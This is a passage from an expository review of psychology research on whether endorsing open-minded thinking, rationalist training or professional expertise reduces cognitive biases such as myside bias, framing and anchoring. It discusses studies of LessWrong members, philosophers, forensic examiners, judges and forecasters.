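Stanovich and Toplak also chose nine contested claims that they expected to appeal to liberals. One was that Donald Trump's campaign staged the July 2024 attempt to assassinate him, and another was that most living white Americans are descended from slave owners. Liberals were more likely to believe each of the nine. Higher AOT scores predicted less belief in five of the claims and did not reliably predict more belief in any. Belief in the assassination claim had a correlation of 0.34 with liberalism and −0.15 with AOT. The AOT correlation is weakened because high scorers lean liberal, and the published correlations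 imply that it would be about −0.31 among people with the same ideology.

This is good evidence that AOT measures more than liberalism, but weaker evidence that high scorers follow the facts. All nine claims were sweeping and critical of their targets, so a general reluctance to agree with such statements would produce the same pattern. Stanovich and Toplak left out claims that appeal to conservatives because high scorers might reject those for political reasons, but without them it is hard to tell whether high scorers judged each claim on the facts or were just cautious about agreeing.

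Careless answers may also contribute. Someone who clicks at random will score near the middle of an AOT scale, which is below average because most people agree with the standards. They will also be bad at telling true conspiracies from false ones. A few such people in an online sample could create some correlation between open-mindedness and accuracy, or strengthen a real one.

### Why endorsement and performance go together

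Stanovich and Toplak think AOT scales measure people's willingness to set aside the answer that comes to mind and work through another possibility. In a well-known problem, people read that Linda is deeply concerned about discrimination and social justice, then judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist bank teller. Many choose the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. To answer correctly, they have to set the description aside and think about how the two groups are related. People who approve of considering alternatives may be more willing to do this.

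The Flinders results support this account, since high scorers were more sensitive to the conflict between the two answers. Some modest results from outside the laboratory also support it. Erceg and colleagues asked friends and acquaintances of their adult participants to rate the quality of the participants' decisions. These ratings correlated at 0.19 with AOT. Their correlation with the factor common to the bias tasks was 0.11, which could have been due to chance. But AOT did not reliably predict how many bad outcomes people reported in their own lives, such as spending more in a month than they could afford. It is also hard to explain on this account why AOT usually fails to predict myside bias, the subject of the next section.

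Ability may explain part of the link between AOT and bias, because able people may both do well on the tasks and know which answers to the questionnaire are respectable. It doesn't seem to explain the whole link, since in most of the studies here AOT still predicts bias among people of equal ability, though less strongly.

Education might also produce both open-minded attitudes and less biased judgment. A university course can teach someone to use base rates and to agree that evidence matters, without the agreement affecting the use of base rates. If education were the main cause, AOT should predict bias much better among Erceg and colleagues' adults, whose education ranged from primary school to doctorates, than among their students, who were all at a similar stage. But the correlations with the common factor were almost the same (0.43 and 0.40). Education may help to explain why AOT and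 the CRT overlapped so much more among the adults, and therefore why AOT added less to the CRT there. The comparison between the samples is rough, because they answered slightly different AOT items and did different numbers of tasks.

Social background may matter in ways that years of schooling do not capture. Across three studies with 1,692 Americans, Pennycook and colleagues found that people who thought beliefs should follow evidence were more accepting of science and more sceptical of paranormal and conspiratorial claims. But these relationships were stronger among Democrats than among Republicans. If valuing evidence by itself led people to better-supported beliefs, the relationships should be about equally strong in both parties. Some Democrats may have learned to value evidence and to accept particular scientific claims from the same teachers and friends.

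These results are all correlations, so they cannot show whether adopting the standards would make anyone less biased. Researchers could test this by persuading a random half of a group that people should look for reasons they might be wrong, without teaching them anything about probability or logic, and then giving everyone the bias tasks. If the persuaded half did no better, AOT scores could still help predict who is less biased, but teaching people to endorse open-mindedness would be a poor way to improve their judgment.

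## Does endorsing open-mindedness make people fairer to views they oppose?

People who score high on scales of actively open-minded thinking (AOT) do better on most bias tasks, but they usually show about as much myside bias as everyone else. Stanovich and Toplak call this "a very troubling finding". If open-minded attitudes protect people from any bias, it should be this one, and Jonathan Baron, who introduced AOT, thinks that avoiding it is central to AOT.

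### Why myside bias is harder to avoid

Tests of belief bias usually tell people what to ignore. In one problem, the premises are that all things that are smoked are good for the health and that cigarettes are smoked, and the conclusion is that cigarettes are good for the health. The instructions stress that participants must assume the premises are true, even if they seem false, so participants know they should set aside what they know about cigarettes. In a typical test of myside bias, participants grade other people's reasoning about abortion without being told to set aside their own opinion of it.

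The beliefs involved also differ. Tests of belief bias mostly use beliefs that facts can settle, while tests of myside bias mostly use convictions, which people care about and see as part of who they are. Facts alone rarely settle convictions. Anyone can look up how much the United States spends on health care, but whether it spends too much depends partly on values. Stanovich and Toplak illustrate the difference with an imaginary planet where roses are always brown. A visitor would accept this readily, but would probably want to argue on hearing that left-handed people there were morally inferior.

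People who score high on actively open-minded thinking may show myside bias because nothing prompts them to notice it, or because they notice that their convictions conflict with fair judgment but follow their convictions anyway. Warning them to set their opinions aside should help much more in the first case than in the second.

### Three designs and the role of intelligence

Intelligence gives little protection against myside bias either, according to *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (Stanovich, West and Toplak, 2013), a review of studies that used several designs.

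One way to measure bias is to have people write arguments on both sides of an issue and subtract the number for the other side from the number for their own, so someone who writes six for their own side and two for the other scores 4. For example, students read that a year at university costs $12,000, of which they pay about $3,500 and taxpayers pay the rest, then wrote arguments for and against making students pay the full cost. On issues like this, students wrote more arguments for their own side, and the gap was no smaller among more able students. Earlier research by David Perkins found that more intelligent people thought of more arguments overall, but this advantage was much smaller for arguments against their own position. Writing more arguments for one's own side isn't always a sign of bias, since people may hold a view because they know more arguments for it.

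Rating arguments avoids that problem, because everyone judges the same material. In studies by Stanovich and West, participants graded arguments about abortion that experts considered roughly equal in quality. Participants strongly preferred arguments on their own side, and this preference was just as common among people with high IQs as among people with low ones.

The most controlled studies give people matched evidence for and against their opinions. Paul Klaczynski and colleagues gave people descriptions of flawed experiments, some supporting their opinions and some contradicting them. People with better verbal ability wrote better critiques of both kinds of experiment, but their bias against unwelcome results was no smaller than other people's.

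Stanovich, West and Toplak describe another matched study, in which some American students read that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. About 78% thought the United States should ban it. Other students read the same figure about the Ford Explorer, the American car it really applied to, and only 51% thought Germany should ban it. Some of this difference may reflect reluctance to tell another country what to do. The difference was the same size among students above and below the median in intelligence. Each student saw only one version, so nothing prompted them to compare the two.

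Most of these participants were university students, whose abilities vary less than the general population's, which would weaken any correlation. The review acknowledges this but notes that several of the correlations were zero, not just low. One study looked at beliefs that suit people's own circumstances, such as smokers' doubts about the dangers of second-hand smoke. The researchers found myside bias on 15 issues, and the bias was not smaller on any of them among the more able half of the students.

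Reflective people may even be more biased in some cases. In *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection*, Kahan (2013) gave Americans the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) and then asked whether it was good evidence of how reflective and open-minded someone is. Before they answered, he told some of them that people who accept climate change score higher on the test, and others that people who doubt it do. Participants rated the test more favorably when told that their own side scored higher. *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 2*, a later review, reports that this tendency was strongest among those who had scored highest on the test.

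### More discerning but no more even-handed

In 1997, Stanovich and West found that people who scored higher on their new scale of actively open-minded thinking (AOT) were moderately better at evaluating arguments, even after accounting for cognitive ability. But someone can be good at evaluating arguments and still favour one side. Suppose a reader rates arguments out of 10. She gives a strong argument 7 and a weak one 4 when both support her view, but gives equally strong and weak arguments 5 and 2 when they oppose it. She distinguishes strong from weak equally well on both sides, but gives every argument on her own side two extra points.

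Later studies measured people's bias toward their own side more directly and found that scores for actively open-minded thinking (AOT) did little to predict it. Among the results Stanovich and Toplak list from their own group is a 2003 study in which AOT did not predict how lopsided people's lists of arguments were. In 2007, Macpherson and Stanovich tested whether AOT and need for cognition (enjoyment of hard thinking) predicted bias in generating arguments and in evaluating evidence. None of the four correlations was significant. Another laboratory, run by Neil Stenhouse, found that AOT did not predict bias in people's ratings of political arguments.

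A comparison of political groups also suggests that actively open-minded thinking (AOT) doesn't reduce myside bias. Conservatives score lower than liberals on AOT scales, but Stanovich and Toplak report that they show no more myside bias.

In *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (2025), Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues measured discernment and myside bias in the same people. In their first study, 274 American Democrats and Republicans judged whether 80 headlines were true. Forty headlines favoured each party, and half of each set were true. In the second study, 222 people, most of them British, did the same for claims about COVID-19 vaccines.

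The researchers used signal detection theory, a method for separating how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. Say a Democrat accepts 14 of the 20 true headlines that favour her party and 6 of the 20 false ones. Of the headlines that favour Republicans, she accepts 10 true and 3 false ones. The formulas convert these shares into positions on a bell curve, written *z*:

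discernment = *z*(share of true headlines accepted) − *z*(share of false headlines accepted)

threshold = −½ × [*z*(share of true headlines accepted) + *z*(share of false headlines accepted)]

Her discernment is about 1.0 for both parties' headlines, but her threshold for accepting a headline is 0 when it favours Democrats and about 0.5 when it favours Republicans. The difference, 0.5, is her myside bias, compared with an average of 0.66 in the first study.

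The table shows how these scores correlated with three traits. Positive numbers in the last two columns mean *more* bias.

| Trait | Discernment, politics | Discernment, vaccines | Myside bias, politics | Myside bias, vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOT | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.13 | −0.12 |
| Cognitive reflection | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.11 | −0.12 |
| Intellectual humility | 0.10 | 0.07 | −0.09 | −0.08 |

People who endorsed actively open-minded thinking (AOT) were better at telling true claims from false ones on both topics. They showed slightly more myside bias about politics, but this largely disappeared (0.05) after accounting for party. They showed slightly less bias about vaccines, though that correlation (−0.12) could easily be due to chance. Measurement error is not a good explanation for these results, because the myside scores had internal consistencies of 0.75 and 0.70. Correcting for unreliability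 would change the vaccine correlation only to about −0.16.

AOT may also fail to predict myside bias because people don't have much of a general tendency toward it. Stanovich and Toplak report that people who are very biased on one issue tend not to be especially biased on others, whereas some beliefs reliably produce more bias than others. A person might weigh evidence fairly on tax policy but not on immigration. They suggest that researchers study what makes certain beliefs resistant to evidence. They also suggest finding out how a person treats evidence on a contested issue by giving them contrary evidence on that issue and observing how they respond.

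### Does open-mindedness increase polarization?

One finding suggested that AOT might do harm. Kahan and Corbin (2016), in *A Note on the Perverse Effects of Actively Open-minded Thinking*, found that liberals and conservatives with high AOT scores disagreed more about whether humans are causing climate change than those with low scores. If closed-mindedness were the main cause of the disagreement, high scorers should have disagreed less.

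Kahan and Corbin suggest that people use the abilities involved in AOT to defend positions they already favour. Baron (2017), in *Comment on Kahan and Corbin*, replied that this contradicts the definition of AOT. Someone who thinks hard only to defend a favourite position is not being actively open-minded, however they score on the questionnaire. The point about the concept is fair, but it doesn't show that the questionnaire, which is what an employer would use, measures open-mindedness. Baron accepts that people may endorse AOT and follow it in most areas, yet have "gaps when they are strongly committed to a particular view".

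Kahan and Corbin's finding that the ideological gap on climate change widens with AOT may not be robust. Stenhouse and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 2018 and found no significant relationship between AOT and the size of the gap. Stanovich and Toplak add that most of Baron's criticisms would shrink Kahan and Corbin's result towards zero without reversing it. The safest conclusion is that AOT does not narrow the gap, and the evidence that it widens the gap is weak.

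A gap in opinion is also an indirect measure of myside bias. Two people can each weigh evidence fairly and still disagree widely because they read different newspapers and trust different experts. If people with high AOT scores read more, their opinions might diverge more for this reason alone.

### Intellectual humility and political bias

The best evidence linking open-mindedness to less myside bias comes from research on intellectual humility. Bowes, Costello and colleagues (2022), in *Stepping Outside the Echo Chamber*, found that intellectually humbler people were less biased across several tasks and political topics in two samples of American adults. The relationship was equally strong on the left and the right, and general modesty did not fully explain it.

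Dolan (2022), in *Greater intellectual humility is associated with reduced political myside bias*, describes a study in which 975 participants filled in three humility questionnaires and did a series of political tasks. In one task, participants read about a Democratic and a Republican candidate who had each reversed their position on an issue, and said whether each was guilty of flip-flopping. In another, candidates made false statements by mistake during a debate, and participants said how forgivable each mistake was. Participants who scored higher on humility gave the two parties' candidates more similar ratings.

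In a third task, participants chose whether a $30,000 scholarship should go to the president of the Young Republicans or the president of the Young Democrats. The student from the opposing party always had better grades, and humbler people were more likely to choose that student. The task had no comparison in which the better student belonged to the participant's own party, so it can't distinguish people who were fair from people who favoured their opponents.

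In an article for SPSP, a society of personality and social psychologists, Bowes reports that humbler participants were better at recognising that arguments for and against a policy were equally strong. When choosing articles to read, they also picked more that contradicted their political views and fewer that confirmed them.

It isn't obvious why humility would predict less myside bias when AOT does not, since the questionnaires are fairly similar. One humility item that Dolan quotes, about being open to revising important beliefs in light of new information, would fit easily into an AOT scale. But humility scales have more items about respect for other people's opinions and feeling threatened by disagreement, which may matter more in politics than a general approval of evidence.

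The type of task may affect the results more than the choice of questionnaire. A participant who has just called the Republican a flip-flopper and then reads about a Democrat who did the same can easily see that the two ratings should match, and someone who thinks of themselves as humble, or wants to look it, can make them match. This is much harder with 80 headlines, because participants would have to keep track of how many claims they had accepted from each side. On that task, Hubeny and colleagues found correlations between humility and myside bias of only −0.09 and −0.08. Accounting for party strengthened the political correlation to −0.17, or about 3% shared variance, but humility still did not reliably predict bias about vaccines. In the earlier comparison between feedback about test scores and judgments about incarceration, people who valued evidence also seemed fairer when inconsistency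 was easy to spot.

There is more evidence that humble people are willing to listen. In research by Porter and Schumann, which Heterodox Academy summarises, people with higher humility chose to see a larger proportion of opposing political views. The researchers also encouraged some participants to think of intelligence as something people can develop, which raised their humility and, in turn, their openness to opposing views. That result is valuable because most of the other evidence is correlational. But willingness to read an opposing article doesn't guarantee a fair judgment of it, since a person can read it to find fault.

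*Facilitating and Hindering Accurate Perceptions of Argument Strength* (Montez and Harwood, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people in which humbler participants were better at telling strong political arguments from weak ones. Like the early AOT results, this is evidence of discernment, which does not guarantee even-handedness. Curiosity may also help, since Kahan, Landrum and colleagues found that people who were more curious about science engaged more openly with information that went against their politics.

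Bowes's participants did not include political extremists, though the relationship held among people with strong political convictions. Dolan quotes her as saying that the reason is still unclear, but that humble people might be less angry at the other side, more concerned with accuracy or more empathetic.

### When distrusting the other side is reasonable

The discussion so far assumes that less myside bias is better, but *Myside Bias Can be a Sign of Good Thinking* (Han, Jayawickreme and Fleeson, 2025) challenges that. In its three studies, myside bias was stronger among people who scored high on need for cognition, AOT and humility, yet the same people were more accurate when they judged arguments for their own side. Han and colleagues suggest that these people may already have thought the issue through, so that their bias reflects careful analysis and personal values.

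Bias and accuracy can rise together. Suppose experts rate each of two opposing arguments 5 out of 7. One person rates both 4, so he is a point too harsh on each but shows no myside bias. Another rates the argument for her own side 5 and the opposing one 4. She shows a bias of one point, but she is more accurate than he is about one argument and equally accurate about the other. If she rated the opposing argument 2, she would still be accurate about her own side but would be treating her opponents unfairly. A study therefore can't show that a bias is harmless by measuring only how accurate people are about their own side.

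Han and colleagues' findings also conflict with those of Bowes and colleagues, who found less bias among humble people. Han and colleagues presented their findings as a conference poster, so for now the findings give more reason to question what myside scores mean than to conclude that good thinkers are more biased.

The broader objection, raised earlier about matched studies, is that people with good grounds for a belief have some reason to distrust evidence against it. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities based on evidence, shows how much distrust is reasonable.

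Take a doctor who is 90% sure that a drug works. She thinks 60% of studies in the field are sound and 40% are flawed. Sound studies reach the right answer 90% of the time, while flawed ones are no better than tossing a coin. She then reads a study which concludes that the drug does not work. There are two ways this could have happened:

sound study, negative result: 0.6 × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.108

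flawed study, negative result: 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.200

The chance that the study is sound is therefore 0.108 ÷ 0.308, or about 35%. If the same study had concluded that the drug works, the chance would have been about 71%. She would rate two studies with identical methods very differently, even though she has no wish for the drug to work. The next table shows the same calculation for doctors who start with different levels of confidence.

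| Confidence that the drug works | Chance a positive study is sound | Chance a negative study is sound | Confidence after a negative study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 60% | 26% |
| 90% | 71% | 35% | 76% |
| 99% | 73% | 24% | 97% |

But the last column shows that the doctor who was 90% sure should now be 76% sure, even though she distrusts the study. If she first decided that the study had only a 35% chance of being sound, and then used that figure to decide how much to lower her confidence, she would end up at about 83%. That would be a mistake, because her low opinion of the study already reflects her belief in the drug, and she would be counting that belief twice.

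The calculation also takes the starting 90% as given. Her suspicion of the new study is reasonable if she reached that figure by reading good trials, but if she reached it because a friend sells the drug, she can apply the theorem correctly and still be badly wrong. The argument also works less well for many political convictions than for drugs, because a value judgment, unlike past trial results, doesn't make contrary studies less likely to be sound.

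### Telling reasonable doubt from wishful thinking

Matched studies and Kahan's experiment with the CRT cannot by themselves separate reasonable doubt from motivated reasoning. A person who honestly believes that climate sceptics are careless thinkers has some reason to doubt a test on which sceptics do well. In *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) list how to tell whether a measured bias comes from motivated reasoning as one of three basic questions the field has yet to answer.

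Hubeny and colleagues tested two explanations of myside bias by looking at who shows the most of it. If the bias protects people's feelings, it should be stronger in people with low self-esteem or a strong need to belong. If it comes from confident prior beliefs, it should be stronger in people who are overconfident or quick to form opinions, and weaker in people who are humble. They measured ten traits that one explanation or the other linked to the bias, and none reliably predicted it across both studies.

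A more direct approach is to measure how confident people are in their opinions before they see the evidence, and how reliable they think such studies are, then calculate how much their opinions should change. Anyone whose opinion changes much less than that is resisting the evidence by their own standards. Researchers can also compare people who are equally confident but care about the issue to different degrees. Under Bayes' theorem, both groups should respond the same way, so a larger bias among those who care more would suggest that the bias is motivated.

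Paying people for accurate answers changes their motives without telling them anything about the topic. If the payment shrinks their bias, some of it was probably motivated or careless, although a bias that survives could still be one they can't notice. Researchers can also invent an issue on which nobody has prior knowledge, randomly give people a stake in one answer, and have them judge evidence for both. Or they can use evidence so weak that no reasonable prior belief would make it worth citing, as the incarceration experiments did with anecdotes and opinions.

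## Are self-described rationalists and trained experts less biased?

Most people in the studies so far were students or online workers, who could agree that evidence matters without giving anything up. Self-described rationalists and trained experts have built an identity or a career on reasoning impartially. If commitment reduces bias, they should be less biased than the public, although they also differ from the public in ability, training and the feedback they get.

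### The LessWrong community

LessWrong is an online community whose members try to improve their reasoning. Many have read the Sequences, a long series of blog posts by Eliezer Yudkowsky about bias, probability and related topics. About 1,200 people answered the community's 2012 survey, which included five questions about bias from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), an organisation that runs workshops on reasoning.

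In the first question, Jack is looking at Anne and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at unmarried George, and if she isn't, married Jack is looking at her. Most people answer that you can't tell without knowing whether Anne is married.

The second question was a choice between $55 today and $75 in 60 days. Taking the smaller sum suggests extreme impatience. The third was about two hospitals, one with 45 births a day and one with 15. The smaller one will have more days on which over 60% of the babies are girls, because small samples vary more. In the fourth, members chose among three migraine drugs. One was clearly worse than Drug B, and including such a decoy tends to make Drug B look better. The fifth tested anchoring by having members draw a random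 number between 0 and 999, say whether the world's tallest redwood was taller or shorter than that many feet, and then estimate its height.

The table compares members with participants in earlier research. It also compares the most involved third of members with the least involved third, based on how they used the site, how much of the Sequences they had read, how long they had belonged, how many points they had from other members' votes, and whether they had been to a meetup.

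| Question | Earlier research | Least involved third | Most involved third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Married person, correct | 13% | 31% | 58% |
| Waited for the larger sum | about 47% | 90% | 93% |
| Hospitals, correct | 22% | 75% | 93% |
| Chose the drug the decoy did not favour | – | 44% | 57% |
| Anchoring, change in estimate per 100 added to the anchor (American members) | 28 to 55 | 9 | 17 |

Members did better than earlier participants on all four questions that allow a comparison. However, many of the earlier participants were ordinary students, while the members' self-reported IQs averaged 139. CFAR estimated that even a member with an IQ of 100 would have done better than the earlier participants. But 100 is about three standard deviations below the members' average, so the estimate applies to almost no actual members.

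Comparing members with one another avoids this problem. Across the first four questions, more involved members tended to give less biased answers, with a correlation of 0.28. A correlation of that size would place about 59% of the more involved half in the less biased half. Intelligence explained little of this. On the question about Anne, for example, accounting for test scores shrank the gap between the most and least involved thirds only from 27 percentage points to 24.

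This relationship is stronger than most of those between questionnaires and single bias tasks, but its cause is unclear. Reading the Sequences may have improved people's reasoning, or people who already reasoned well may have enjoyed the site more and stayed. Involvement also doesn't measure commitment, since someone can care a lot about reasoning and rarely visit a website.

Involved members may also have seen the problems before. CFAR tried to avoid biases that the site had discussed in detail, but the hospital problem comes from one of the most famous papers in the field, and one member thought the question about Anne had appeared on the site. The anchoring results suggest that familiarity mattered. People who know the research may already know the answer to the hospital problem, but they can't tell from it how far a number has shifted their own estimate. The most involved members were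 no less anchored than the least involved (the difference in the table could easily be chance), even though anyone who knew the research could have guessed why they were drawing a random number before making an estimate.

The migraine question is also hard to interpret. CFAR had no comparison group that chose between only two drugs, and a simple calculation of costs and benefits arguably favours the drug that the more involved members chose. Those members may have been more inclined to do the calculation without being any less susceptible to decoys.

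Members did badly on calibration, the match between people's stated probabilities and how often they are right. They guessed the year Thomas Bayes was born and gave the probability that their guess was within 20 years. The average probability was 34%, but only about 16% of the guesses were that close. Among the 118 people who were about 50% confident, 17% were right. About 210 members with at least two years in the community and a record of well-received posts did no better.

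One commenter on *2012 survey results* objects that the result rests on a single question. People are overconfident about questions that are harder than they look and underconfident about questions that are easier than they look, so a fair test needs many questions for these errors to average out. The question about Bayes may well have been misleading, because Bayesian statistics seems modern. He was born in 1701, but half of the members guessed 1780 or later. The previous year's calibration results had been encouraging. The 2012 result therefore can't show that members are generally overconfident, though it gives no reason to think they are unusually well calibrated.

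### A year after a rationality workshop

To separate the effects of training and selection, researchers need to test the same people before and after training, or compare them with similar people who received none. Keys took the first approach in *2015 Longitudinal Study*, which surveyed people who attended four-day CFAR workshops in 2014 and 2015. Of the 196 who filled in a survey shortly before their workshop, 135 filled in another about a year later.

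The surveys covered four kinds of bias or reasoning error. Keys worried that people would do better the second time because they remembered the questions, so half of the participants answered each question before the workshop and the other half answered it afterwards. On the question about Anne, 34% of those asked before the workshop and 43% of those asked after it were right. With only about 60 people in each group, the result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 8 percentage points to a rise of about 26. Even before the workshop, participants showed no detectable bias on the other questions, which were about anchoring, framing and calibration, so an improvement on those would have been hard to detect.

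Participants did describe themselves more favorably after the workshop. They said they found a useful new technique every 59 days on average, compared with every 98 days before. Their ratings of how effectively they approached projects rose by 0.45 standard deviations. Keys acknowledges that workshops may have taught people which answers sound good. For example, participants learn that it is wise to anticipate obstacles, and one of the questions about projects was whether they do so.

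People might also have improved without the workshop. Keys had no control group, because randomly assigning one would have meant keeping willing participants away for a year. Some indirect evidence suggests that ordinary personal growth was not the main cause, since participants who answered the second survey after 15 months had improved no more than those who answered after six. But people may still have signed up when their lives were going badly and then recovered.

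A decade later, people still cite this study as evidence for the workshops. *My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop*, an attendee's account, compares the rise in participants' satisfaction with their work to the effect of antidepressants and calls the results impressive. The comparison favors CFAR because the drugs' effect is measured as improvement over a placebo, while CFAR's figure is the total change over a year, including any that would have happened without the workshop. Greater satisfaction with work also doesn't show that participants became less biased.

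### Philosophers

Professional philosophers have much more training than someone who has attended a four-day workshop. Many teach logic, and much of moral philosophy consists of working out which differences between cases matter. If expertise keeps irrelevant differences from affecting anyone's judgments, it should do so for philosophers.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants judged two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In one, someone can save them by flipping a switch that diverts the boxcar towards one person. In the other, someone can save them by pushing a man into the boxcar's path or dropping him there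 through a trapdoor. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

The order of the cases affected the ratings, with flipping the switch averaging 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. The philosophers' ratings shifted about as much as everyone else's. People who had just condemned pushing or dropping a man tended to rate flipping the switch more like that action, whereas seeing the switch first changed ratings of pushing or dropping much less. A wish to be consistent may even have contributed to the effect, because people who give both cases the same rating settle on one that depends on which case they saw first.

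Participants also answered problems like the one about the disease that threatens 600 lives. The table shows how many chose the gamble in the first such problem they saw.

| Wording | Philosophers | Other academics |
|---|---|---|
| How many people will die | 79% | 83% |
| How many people will be saved | 32% | 43% |
| Difference | 47 points | 40 points |

The wording had a large effect on both philosophers and other academics. The effect was slightly larger among philosophers, but that difference could be chance. The published confidence interval implies that the philosophers' framing effect, measured as an odds ratio, could be anywhere from about a quarter smaller than the other academics' to about twice as large. Philosophical training could therefore still reduce the effect modestly, but not eliminate it.

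Schwitzgebel and Cushman also looked for conditions in which expertise might help. They told half the participants to think of arguments against their first reaction and to consider other ways of describing each case, then made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took up to twice as long but were just as susceptible to order and framing. Philosophers who said either that they knew the problems or that they already had stable opinions about them did no better.

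Even philosophers who claimed expertise on the issues being tested were no less affected. But these groups were small (about 20% of philosophers claimed expertise on the trolley problem and 13% on framing effects), so the study could have missed a moderate advantage. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two trolley cases equally when the switch case came first and 56% when it came second, compared with 42% and 52% of the other philosophers. Nothing suggests that the specialists are less biased, and their larger shift is only weak evidence that they are more biased, because it falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06) and came from one of many comparisons.

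The philosophers may have been responding sensibly to the wording. David Mandel has argued that people may read "200 people will be saved" as meaning at least 200. On that reading, the sure option is better in the version about saving lives. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that people should then have responded to the wording in the same way in the second problem they saw, but their choices moved closer to an even split. Experts on framing should also have known that the numbers were meant to be exact.

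Philosophers seem to have some advantages in reasoning. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite research in which philosophers did unusually well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, and another study in which philosophy graduate students were much better than schoolteachers and others at evaluating arguments. Philosophy may teach these skills or attract people who already have them. But philosophers still showed order and framing effects. Similarly, in research on myside bias, people who were good at evaluating arguments were often no more even-handed than others.

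Lack of feedback could explain the gap. Students can find out when they make a mistake in a logic exercise, but nothing shows philosophers when their verdict about the boxcar is wrong or when it depends on the order of the cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that feedback-based training might work better than more reflection. They found their results surprising and still suspect that people with enough expertise can resist such effects. According to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, later research has confirmed their findings.

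Intelligence analysts may do no better than philosophers. Schwitzgebel and Cushman describe a 2014 study in which Valerie Reyna and colleagues found that analysts were more susceptible than college students to framing in the disease problem.

### Forensic examiners

Courts rely on forensic examiners to decide questions such as whether two fingerprints came from the same person, without being influenced by what the police suspect. In 2017, Kukucka and colleagues surveyed examiners and found that they saw bias more readily in their field than in themselves.

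This looks like the bias blind spot, and in this profession the mistake could send someone to prison. But the survey measured what examiners believe about bias, and blind-spot scores are a weak indicator of how biased a person is. To measure the bias itself, a laboratory could give examiners the same pair of prints, telling some that the suspect had confessed and others that he had an alibi.

Examiners also have little chance to discover their own errors, because an examiner who declares a match rarely gets independent proof of who left the print. A conviction may look like confirmation, even though the examiner's testimony helped produce it. Years of such cases could make examiners more confident without making them more accurate. Mixing test cases with known answers into their ordinary work would give them independent feedback.

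### Judges

Federal judges in the United States explicitly commit to impartiality by swearing an oath. In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich tested 167 federal magistrate judges for five common errors: anchoring, framing, hindsight bias (seeing past events as more predictable than they were), overestimating one's own abilities, and the inverse fallacy.

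The inverse fallacy means confusing the probability of the evidence if someone is innocent with the probability that they are innocent given the evidence. Suppose a forensic test wrongly matches one innocent person in 1,000. In a city of a million people with one culprit, it would match about 1,000 innocent people as well as the culprit. Without other evidence, a man who matches therefore has about a 0.1% chance of being guilty, but someone who commits the fallacy would say 99.9%.

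All five errors significantly affected the judges' decisions, although the judges seemed somewhat less susceptible than lay people to framing and the inverse fallacy. Practice could explain the advantage on framing, since judges regularly hear two lawyers describe the same facts in opposite ways. But judges are a selected group of successful lawyers, and they may have been less susceptible before they became judges. Comparing new judges with experienced ones would help separate these explanations, particularly if researchers retested the same judges after several years on the bench.

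The latest evidence on anchoring is less favourable to experts. In *Anchoring's Absurd Influence on Judging*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2026) report that a street address influenced the numerical judgments of 563 judges from many jurisdictions. An address is irrelevant to what an injury is worth, so judges have no good reason to be influenced by it. Many other anchors in court might carry some information. For example, a plaintiff who demands $5 million may have worse injuries than one who demands $50,000, so a judge could have good reason to award more.

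Experiments on judges have limits too. *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a review, argues that only fairly realistic experiments, especially those with real judges, are likely to apply to actual courts, because most of the evidence shows lay people behaving very differently from judges. The studies by Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich use real judges, but a judge answering a written problem has less time, less information and less at stake than in a trial, where lawyers can also challenge a number that makes no sense. The bias in real cases could therefore be considerably larger or smaller.

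Judges also get little feedback. An appeal court may correct a mistake about the law, but nobody can tell a judge that the right award for a broken leg was $80,000, or that the judge would have awarded less if the claimant had asked for less. Forecasters get more feedback because they can compare every prediction with what happened.

The researchers who ran the judge studies recommend, on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, changing how judges reach a number. They say that offering a second, opposing anchor doesn't work because people tend to focus on one of the two. Avoiding irrelevant numbers helps when it is possible. When it isn't, well-designed sentencing guidelines can limit the damage, though they may cause other problems. A judge can follow a guideline without noticing the anchor or admitting to being biased.

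## What identified the superforecasters?

In a forecasting tournament, every question eventually has a known answer, so organisers can rank participants by accuracy. From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, ran a tournament on world events, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by a certain date. Five university-based research groups competed to produce the most accurate probabilities. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, for which the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers recruited thousands of volunteers. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the project's best method of combining the volunteers' forecasts was on the right side of 50% for 86% of daily forecasts.

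Each year the project put the most accurate 2% of its forecasters in elite teams and called them superforecasters. According to *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023), it chose them by a single measure, their rank at the end of a season of about nine months and more than 100 questions. Volunteers also filled in questionnaires, including one on actively open-minded thinking (AOT), but the researchers used these to study what accurate forecasters had in common, not to select them. Popular accounts sometimes wrongly suggest that the project chose superforecasters for how they think. David Epstein's book *Range*, for example, says that it looked for the "foxiest" forecasters, meaning people who draw on many ideas instead of one big one.

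### Scoring a forecast

The project's researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score. For each possible answer to a question, they squared the difference between the forecaster's probability and the outcome (1 if that answer came true, 0 if it didn't), then added the squares. On a yes-or-no question, the score runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete confidence in the wrong answer.

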